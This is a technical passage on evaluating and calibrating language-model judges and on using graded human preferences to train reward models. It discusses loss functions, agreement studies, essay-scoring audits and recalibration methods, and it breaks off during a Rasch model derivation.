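A model judge's probability of 0.6 for A could reflect a small advantage that everyone would notice, or predict a 6–4 split among raters. It could also mean that the judge can't tell which of two contradictory claims is true, even though one answer is much better. A judge that gives A 0.95 when A comes first and 0.25 when A comes second also averages 0.60.

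The usual method of training reward models assumes that preference strength and vote share rise together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method rewrites the strength parameters in the Bradley-Terry model as rewards, so the probability of preferring A to B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A 60 percent vote share then corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, however strongly the raters feel. A unanimous vote corresponds to no finite gap, even if every rater said the preference was slight.

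### How human grades become labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added graded comparisons to the HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators could rate either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they couldn't choose a tie. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers took the three most similar grades and rounded their average to a whole number. They dropped the pair if those three grades were more than two points apart.

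This rule can give a divisive pair a stronger label than a pair everyone agrees on. If three people say A is much better and two say B is much better, the three most similar grades all favour A, and the label is "much better". If all five say A is slightly better, the label is "slightly better". When two people slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the average rounds to 0. About 22 percent of pairs got a label of 0, which no annotator could have chosen, and the researchers left them out of training.

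Raw agreement on direction and strength together was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the filtering and to 0.878 without the zeros, but the filtering kept the most similar grades, which is bound to raise agreement.

The same annotators had just scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and these scores give some idea of what the preference grades meant to them. The preference grade correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two scores. Slight preferences mostly went with a difference of one point (58 percent), and strong ones with a difference of three or four (93 percent). When the two scores were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of cases, so the comparison revealed differences that the scores didn't show. The correlation may be strong partly because the annotators tried to be consistent with the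 scores they had just given.

Different groups of people may also use the grades differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons graded with the same options. The grades peaked near "better" on each side for general, science and coding questions, but near zero for multilingual questions. Annotators from Scale AI graded the first three categories, while those from another company, Translated, graded the multilingual one. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of chats.

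Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where zero was the most common grade, and the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too. Whatever the cause, a developer who pools grades from several groups shouldn't assume that "better" means the same thing in each.

### Judges with more options

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models compare three replies to someone who had fallen out with a friend. Two replies came from strong models, and the third was a generic expression of sympathy. The judges either chose A or B or used a graded scale with a stronger and a weaker verdict for each side. The study tested both formats with and without a tie option. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times with the replies in each order.

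When judges repeated a comparison at temperature 0, they gave their most common verdict 98 percent of the time with coarse options and 96 percent with graded ones. Swapping the order of the replies had a bigger effect. Judges favoured the same reply in both orders 91 percent of the time with coarse options, but only 80 percent with graded ones. Changing from a strong verdict to a weak one for the same reply still counts as agreement here, so the graded options seem to have made judges change which reply they favoured more often. Removing the tie option made little difference.

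This is weak evidence against grades because it comes from a single dilemma. Most of the consistency figures for individual judges are exactly 50 or 100 percent, which suggests that each was calculated from only two pairs of replies. If so, four or five judges switching sides on one pair would explain the whole difference. The test was also easy. In the main study, which used graded options without ties on 100 dilemmas, the average judge was consistent only 49 percent of the time.

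The main study counted a strong verdict as three wins. Judges that gave more strong verdicts tended to separate the competing models less clearly. Only 0.1 percent of Claude 3 Opus's verdicts were strong, and it separated the models second best. In the earlier test, half of its verdicts were strong, so it could use the strong grade when one reply was plainly worse. Zhao and colleagues ran a study with people, who chose the better reply but didn't rate how much better it was, so their choices can't show whether a judge's strong verdicts match strong human preferences.

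*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares scales with two options (A or B), three (A, B or a tie) and five (a tie, or either one "slightly" or "significantly" better). The table shows results on MT-Bench for judges that gave no explanation, with their probabilities averaged over both orders of A and B. As before, accuracy covers only the unanimous pairs, and the error is the mean squared error against the average human vote.

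| Options | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, error | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 0.101 | 76.5% | 0.135 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 0.097 | 70.8% | 0.155 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 0.087 | 64.8% | 0.153 |

The small Llama model's accuracy fell by almost 12 points with the extra options. GPT-4o lost no accuracy and predicted the human vote better with five options, although its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 84.7 percent when it explained itself first. GPT-4o's use of "slightly" and "significantly" therefore carried some information about vote share. This doesn't show whether the labels also matched human preference strengths, because MT-Bench's human raters only chose a winner or a tie.

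A short experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering it. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave GPT-4o and Llama the annotation guidelines from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared their judgment distributions with the human grades. Both judges showed severe position bias. The spread of their distributions did not correlate with how much the annotators disagreed, and the full distributions matched the human grades less well than a single typical verdict did. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, and both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current judges. It does show that giving a judge the human guidelines doesn't guarantee human-like grades.

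### Margins and weights in training

The basic Bradley-Terry loss for training a reward model ignores grades. Write $\Delta$ for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which falls as the gap widens. Two variants add a number $m$ for the strength of the preference:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

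Meta introduced the margin loss for *Llama 2*. In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the scaled loss, in which $m$ ranges from 1 to 3.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart, measured as the drop in loss per unit of extra gap.

| Current gap | Human grade | Basic | Margin | Scaled |
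|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly better ($m=1$) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | Much better ($m=3$) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Slightly better ($m=1$) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Much better ($m=3$) | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 1, both variants produce a much larger gradient for the "much better" pair. At a gap of 4, the scaled loss has a gradient close to zero, while the margin loss still widens the gap.

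The margin loss uses the grade to set a distance between the rewards of the two responses. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, each step up the verbal scale adds one unit of reward to that distance. The scaled loss weights each pair by its grade, so a "slightly better" pair counts once and a "much better" pair counts as if the model had trained on it three times.

Grades used as weights need a true zero, which the verbal labels don't provide. Renumbering Meta's grades from 0–3 to 1–4 would add one unit to every margin and leave the steps between them unchanged. Under the scaled loss, the same change would raise the weight of "negligibly better" from zero to a quarter of the top grade's weight.

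Weighting also means that the reward model's probability no longer predicts how people would vote. Suppose a developer trains on individual verdicts, and for one pair six people say A is slightly better while four say B is much better. If the weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the totals are 6 for A and 12 for B. The scaled loss then favours B although most people preferred A, which may be what the developer wants.

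Both variants' losses keep falling as the gap between two responses grows, so neither variant penalizes a model for putting a very large gap between them when people rated one only "slightly better" than the other.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested all three losses on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with 6,766 training pairs. They trained the reward model both directly and after first training it to predict the human helpfulness scores. The figures are percentages on RewardBench.

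| Starting point | Basic | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| After training on helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times, and the margin loss gained little or nothing, but the differences are small and the paper gives only one result for each setting. When trained directly, the scaled version did better than the basic one on difficult chat questions (83.5 against 80.3 percent) and on safety, but worse on reasoning. The model trained only to predict helpfulness scores, without any comparisons, reached 93.0 percent, so most of this accuracy was possible without the grades.

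### Learning the steps between grades

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data determine the steps. In their method each grade covers a range of reward gaps, and training fits the thresholds between the ranges along with the rewards. With invented thresholds at 0.4, 1.2 and 2.5, and the same values below zero for the other side, a gap of 1 gives these probabilities:

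| Much better | Better | Slightly better | Equal | Other response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 27% | 20% | 16% | 20% |

If people grade the pair "slightly better", a gap of 5 now raises the loss, because that gap makes a stronger grade too likely. In this example, the range for "better" is wider than the range for "slightly better", so the method doesn't need equal steps between grades.

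The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons. They also tried fixed soft labels, which turn four grades into target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. These probabilities are evenly spaced, but they correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so the difference between the top two gaps is about two and a half times the difference between the bottom two. The next table shows the published accuracies averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. RM-Bench is a harder test for reward models.

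| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Fixed soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds, same for both sides | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Learned thresholds, separate for each side | 75.1% | 60.1% |

Learned thresholds that were the same for both sides had the best averages and won 7 of the 12 comparisons. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 of 12, so its advantage in the earlier study did not clearly carry over. The models in the last two rows differ by only three adjustable numbers out of billions, yet their accuracies differ by more than three points. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as support for symmetry in human preferences, but it may also reflect large variation between training runs.

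These comparisons don't include the basic loss, so they can't show whether using grades helps at all. In a separate comparison on RewardBench, the model trained with the basic loss made 433 errors and the model trained with learned thresholds made 282, although the accuracies in the paper's main results imply nearly 400 errors or more for the second model. The average size of an error also fell by 87 percent, from 3.83 to 0.50 units of reward. But the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep rewards on a smaller scale, so part of that drop may come from the smaller scale.

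The trained model could also predict the human grade. On 448 test pairs with seven possible labels, it was exactly right for 29.7 percent and within one grade for 72.5 percent. Always answering "equal" would score roughly 22 and 55 percent, judging by the spread of labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. When the researchers fitted thresholds to finished reward models, the results were worse than this constant guess (at best 16.1 percent exact and 48.7 percent within one grade). This suggests the fitting went wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence for training the model and thresholds together.

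Other recent work has the reward model predict a rating instead of a single reward. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses its ordinary token output to give each response a probability for every level of an ordered scale. It learns from pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

### Soft labels from a model judge

In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the preferences. Its prompt shows two responses and ends where the judge should write "1" or "2". The software reads the probabilities of the two tokens, rescales them to sum to one, and repeats this with the responses swapped. The training target for A is the average:

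$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{“1”} \mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{“2”} \mid B \text{ first})\big]$$

With $\Delta$ now standing for A's reward minus B's, the loss is

$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. If A gets a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the target $p$ is the average, 0.60, and training moves the gap $\Delta$ toward 0.41. A hard label would record only that A won, and training would keep widening the gap.

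The loss treats every target of 0.60 alike, whether it comes from a slight difference, an expected split among raters or position bias. Overconfidence also matters, because raising the target from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the required gap from 4.6 to 6.9, although the judge may be no more reliable. A written explanation narrows the judgment distribution, so it can also turn a soft label into an almost hard one.

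As with separate scores, soft judgments predict human votes better than hard ones. With three options and no explanation, GPT-4o's squared error on MT-Bench was 0.142 with one verdict from each order and 0.097 with averaged probabilities. Llama's error fell from 0.176 to 0.155. These results don't show whether soft labels are also better for training. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not compare training on soft labels with training on the judge's written verdicts, and they point out that the RLAIF paper did not either. The fixed soft labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* had the lowest averages in the table above, but those labels came from human grades and preset probabilities, so they are a poor guide to how a judge's own probabilities would perform.

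### Accurate rankings from shifted grades

A judge's grades can be useful for training even if they don't match human grades. Afsharrad and colleagues moved human labels by one grade and retrained the reward model. Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm. RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward, and the learned thresholds can adjust to a consistent shift. Training on grades from a judge whose "much better" corresponds to a person's "better" might therefore produce an equally accurate reward model.

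Training on comparisons also does not determine the absolute level of the rewards. *HelpSteer2* explains that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes both responses' rewards equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Recording preference strength does not remove this problem, because the margin and scaled losses, soft labels and learned thresholds all depend only on the gap. A response to one prompt with a reward of 4 may be worse than a response to another prompt with a reward of 2. A model trained to predict human scores from 0 to 4 avoids this problem because its output has to match each response's score separately.

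## Agreement studies and calibration to human scores

A developer who wants to report a judge's score as a number, not just pick the better of two responses, needs to know how people would have scored the same texts. Agreement studies show this, and the developer can also use their data to correct the judge's scores.

### Agreement by trait

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 151 people and three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated 300 replies for five traits, using the same statements and five-point scale. No judge rated replies from its own provider's models. The correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusal).

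The table gives intraclass correlations. The "people" column shows the reliability of the average human rating of a reply, and the "judges" column shows the reliability of a single judge.

| Trait | People | Judges | People with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
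| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The concreteness of the traits explains much of this order. A rater can point to a refusal or a disclaimer in the text, but whether a reply is deferential depends on what the rater thinks it should have said. Responsiveness fits this explanation less well, because it is a broad, evaluative trait on which people agreed least, yet the judges matched them almost as well as on verbosity. Five traits are too few to settle whether concreteness explains the order, and the paper presents the order only as a description.

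Noisy human ratings only partly explain the low figures. A rating's correlation with any other measure should not exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, which is 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges came close to that limit on guardedness (0.60) but fell far short of it on deference (0.14).

Agreement was higher for whole models than for single replies. Averaging each model's ratings over the same 300 replies gave correlations of 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models by guardedness but unreliable on any one reply.

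People and judges may be rating different things even on a concrete trait such as verbosity. Across the 25 models, verbosity ratings had a correlation with word count of 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people, so the judges may have mostly measured length. But noise in the human ratings could account for most of the difference, because the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for that would raise 0.44 to about 0.79.

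### Mean gaps by model family

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used GPT-5 to score work that 162 people produced with help from GPT or Claude models. To check the judge, three members of the researchers' lab scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubric, without knowing which model each person had used. The table shows rank correlations. The last column, calculated from the first, estimates how well one more human rater would match the average of the three.

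| Task | Between two people | GPT-5 with the human average | Expected for a fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge, GPT-5, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, since both sets of correlations average 0.30. But the judge was compared with the average of three people's scores, which is easier to match than one person's. Compared with how well a fourth person would be expected to match that average, GPT-5 did slightly better on images, where there was a target picture to compare with, and about half as well on the two writing tasks. With 54 submissions per task, each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

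GPT-5 also gave higher scores than the human raters, by an average of 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and 0.15 points for work done with Claude models. The human raters scored the GPT submissions 0.12 points above the Claude submissions, and GPT-5 scored them 0.29 points above. Favouritism towards its own family would produce this pattern, but the difference between the 0.33 and 0.15 gaps was not significant (p = 0.07). The data are compatible both with no favouritism and with a bias of more than a third of a point. A Claude judge scoring the same submissions would have been a useful comparison.

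The judge's scores had a higher rank correlation with the human scores for Claude submissions (0.48) than for GPT submissions (0.18). The published p-values imply about 27 participants in each group, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

### When several scores are defensible

These comparisons treat the average human score as the right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that many rating tasks are *indeterminate*, meaning a careful person can find more than one answer reasonable. The form still requires one answer, and people and judges may choose between the reasonable ones in different ways.

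Suppose 100 people see a borderline comment, and the form asks whether it is toxic. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 60 would accept either. If those 60 give the writer the benefit of the doubt five times in six, 10 of them answer "yes" and 50 answer "no". The form records 30 percent "yes" and 70 percent "no":

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 1/6\\ 0 & 1 & 5/6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.2\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

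The last vector gives the shares of people who accept only "yes", only "no" and both. The matrix describes how people choose from the answers they accept. The full model adds a second matrix for careless mistakes. The same 30–70 split would appear if 30 people were sure the comment was toxic and 70 were sure it wasn't, so the recorded answers are not enough to distinguish the two situations.

This can rank judges in the wrong order. Say a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic. Eighty percent would accept that label here, so the site should hide the comment. But the recorded majority answer is "no", so a judge that answers "yes" appears to be wrong. If the test set contains many such comments, the developer will choose the judge that makes worse decisions.

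The remedy is to have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable and to compare judges with these sets of answers, which Guerdan and colleagues call *response sets*. On a yes/no form, a "maybe" option has the same effect if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a 1–5 scale, a rater torn between 3 and 4 could mark both.

Guerdan and colleagues first tested this with five commercial models that judged toxicity. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one selected with response sets. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of up to 31 percent. Both figures describe bad cases, so the usual loss may be much smaller. Few developers have the data the method needs. Existing datasets mostly contain single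 choices, and recovering response sets from them requires assumptions about how people choose when unsure.

### What the alternative annotator test licenses

A correlation of 0.5 may be poor on one task but as good as any person could manage on another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore compares the judge with individual human annotators. It leaves out each annotator in turn and tests whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator does. A preset margin allows the judge to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. Using ten datasets, six models and four prompting techniques, the paper found that models could sometimes replace a human annotator, and that closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones.

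The test works only if the same people label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (*AltRA-Test*, 2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of such tests, so they designed a version that needs only several human labels per item. Their software repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a panel of at least three human labels for each. It replaces one label in each panel with the judge's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95 percent of the draws.

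The default margin allows disagreement to rise by a tenth of its level among people. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. If people's alpha is 0.90, the margin is 0.01 and the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.89.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on 18 models. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95, although trying five techniques also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for a decision.

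A pass supports using the judge in place of one typical annotator, for texts of the same kind and with the same prompt and model. It is weaker support for replacing the whole panel, because three runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, while three people's mistakes partly cancel out. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and they advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2.

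A judge can also pass even if its average score differs from people's. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and an alpha of 0.60, using the version of alpha that treats the scale's steps as equal. A judge that is as noisy as a person but scores everything 0.4 points too low would lower a three-label panel's alpha to about 0.56. So a judge with a bias just under 0.4 points could pass, given enough items. If a developer uses a fixed score cutoff, that bias could change many decisions.

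### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most detailed evidence on such biases comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay marking. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who discloses substantial help from language models in collecting and analysing the data and drafting the text. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before the main data collection and published the scores and code, but no outside body can confirm the date of the plan.

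Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points for each of five competencies, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked every essay. Each judge scored every essay three times at temperature 0.7, without writing out its reasons.

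The table shows results for six of the judges on the Brazilian essays. The error is the root mean squared difference from the human score, in the same units as the scores. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the error that would remain if each judge's average matched the human average.

| Judge | Average minus human average | Correlation with human scores | Error | Error without the average gap |
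|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

All 12 correlations lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges were nearly interchangeable by that measure. Yet the scores Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays differed by 219 points on average. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest raw error but the smallest error once its severity was removed, so a developer who chose by raw error would have rejected the judge that was easiest to improve.

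The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with one set of marks per essay and no record of who gave them. It is therefore uncertain how strict each judge was compared with a trained examiner. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point difference, which is between two judges.

The English essays allow a better comparison with humans. The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33 percent, depending on the essay set. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. Every judge was stricter than the human raters on all four sets.

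The judges' severity also varied with essay quality. On the Brazilian essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because essays reach the top fifth partly through a human marker's generosity, and a second score will tend to be lower. Sunkavalli could avoid this problem with the English essays by grouping them by one person's score and comparing the judges with the other person's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they did not on the third and stretched it on the fourth.

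A judge's severity depends on the prompt as well. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores moved severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

Scoring all five competencies in one reply also let a judge's general impression of an essay influence every sub-score. Using a separate call for each competency roughly halved this *halo effect* in a test with six cheap judges. Sunkavalli could not establish whether the effect is stronger in judges than in people, because two ways of comparing them gave opposite results.

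### Repeated calls and new versions

Running a judge several times makes its score more stable. Sunkavalli measures stability as the share of variance that comes from the essays and not from random differences between runs:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three with two. But differences between runs made up only 7.8 percent of the total variance in scores. Differences in the judges' average severity made up 16.7 percent, and their disagreements about particular essays another 14.3 percent. Extra runs reduce neither of these, so Sonnet 4.6 would still score 189 points too low however many times it was run.

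Sunkavalli tested accuracy by checking whether a judge, averaged over three runs, came as close to the human score as the two trained raters came to each other. The best judge did so on one of the four English sets, with an error of 2.63 against 2.74 between the raters. On the other three, its error was clearly larger than the raters', for example 3.54 against 1.88.

Replacing a judge with a newer version changed the scores every time. Each row of the next table compares the average scores that two models gave the same Brazilian essays.

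| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They went in different directions, even within the Sonnet line, so a developer can't predict the next shift. Sunkavalli had expected agreement with people to stay flat while severity changed, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on one company's platform, so changes in how it ran the models could explain some of the shifts.

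A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing hadn't changed. To catch this, it can keep a fixed set of essays and score them with both versions. In simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. It helps to do this before the provider withdraws the old version, as happened with Sonnet 4 on Sunkavalli's account midway through the study.

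### Linear recalibration

With human scores for a sample of texts, a developer can correct the judge's scale. The simplest corrections are straight lines:

$$\hat{y} = \bar{h} + b\,(x - \bar{m})$$

Here $x$ is the judge's score for a new text, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ are the human and judge averages on the sample. The slope $b$ depends on what the developer wants. A slope of 1 only removes the average gap. *Regression* uses $b = r s_h/s_m$, where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the human and judge standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between their scores, which gives the smallest squared error of any straight line. *Equating* uses $b = s_h/s_m$, which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the human ones.

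Suppose human scores on the sample average 600 with a standard deviation of 180, the judge's scores average 450 with a standard deviation of 120, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The slopes are then 1, 0.75 and 1.5. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed scores and a pass mark of 700, which 29 percent of the texts reach under human scoring.

| Correction | A judge's 300 becomes | A judge's 600 becomes | Error | Share that passes |
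|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 600 | 218 | 2% |
| Average gap only | 450 | 750 | 159 | 20% |
| Regression | 488 | 713 | 156 | 13% |
| Equating | 375 | 825 | 180 | 29% |

Regression is the most accurate method for a single text, so it would suit an estimate of one answer's score. But it pulls scores towards the middle, so too few texts pass. Equating has the largest error of the three methods and doesn't always pass the right texts, but it passes the right number, so it would suit a report on what share of a model's answers are excellent.

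Sunkavalli tested similar corrections on the Brazilian essays. This analysis is exploratory because it was not in the original plan. Sunkavalli derived each correction from 100 essays with human scores and tested it on 400 others, repeating this for 200 random splits. The errors are averages over the judges. The last two columns show the shares of all essays that Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed and wrongly passed at a pass mark of 600.

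| Correction | Error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Average gap only | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

(An *equipercentile* correction replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile.)

Correcting the average gap cut false fails from 56 to 10 percent, but false passes rose from 1 to 16 percent, so the judge still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone. More human scores would help little, since the error had already fallen to 167 with 10 essays and was 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

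The remaining error is large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the human average would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than this baseline, and the best correction did only 14 percent better than it.

The judges' correlation with people, 0.515 on average, explains these figures. The error after regression should be $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 154 points, which is what the linear correction achieved. The error after equating should be $s_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, or about 177. Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile method's poor result to overfitting, but this formula predicts nearly the observed error at any sample size.

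### Learned mappings

Any correction based only on the judge's score treats all texts with that score alike. If a judge gives 500 to a long, empty essay and to a short, sharp one, both get the same corrected score. Telling them apart requires more information about the text or the judge's reasons.

In LLM-Rubric (2024), the judge answers several questions about a text, and a small neural network learns to predict the overall score a particular person would give from the probabilities of all the possible answers. The network can learn that some questions matter more than others and that some raters are stricter than others. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a simpler model, which treats the difference between judge and human as a linear function of measurable features of the text. A developer can then see, for example, how much more the judge rewards length than people do.

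These methods estimate more parameters than a straight-line fit. Estimating an average gap takes perhaps 30 human scores, while the small network that Kumar and colleagues trained used about 2,900. Sunkavalli didn't test this kind of mapping, so we don't know how much of the remaining 154 points it could remove. A developer would also have to recheck the mapping whenever the judge or prompt changes, and probably refit it with new scores from the judge. The human scores can be reused as long as the new texts resemble the old ones.

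## Rating-scale models of whether scores mean the same

Straight-line corrections can bring a judge's scores closer to human scores without making the two mean the same thing. To mean the same thing, the scores need measurement invariance, which means that the expected score $X$ for a text of quality $\theta$ is the same whichever group of raters $g$ scores it.

$$E[X \mid \theta, g] = E[X \mid \theta]$$

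A model judge's scores must mean the same as people's scores at every level of quality and for every kind of text, so neither a high correlation nor equal averages can establish that they do. Suppose people give a bad, a mediocre and a good text average scores of 1, 3 and 5, and a model judge gives them 2, 3 and 4. The overall averages are equal and the correlation is 1, but a 4 from the judge means the same as a 5 from people.

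A bias towards some texts can be just as hard to detect. Suppose human raters gave each score from 1 to 5 to one long answer and one short answer. If a judge adds half a point to every long answer's score and subtracts half a point from every short one's, its average still matches the human average, and its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the human scores.

Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, so testing for invariance requires a model that estimates it from the ratings.

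### The many-facet Rasch model

The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it predicts a student's chance of answering a question from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the rater. It starts from two neighbouring categories, $k-1$ and $k$, and sets the log-odds of the higher one:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

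Here $\theta_n$ is the level of text $n$ and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$ on the form, meaning how hard it is to get a high rating on it. The rater's severity is $\alpha_j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two categories. All four are in log-odds units, called *logits*.

Adding these equations from the first step up to step $k$ compares category $k$ with the lowest category, 0:

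$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_0} = k(\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j) - (\tau_1 + \dots + \tau_k)$$

Exponentiating gives each category a weight, and dividing the weights by their sum gives the probabilities.

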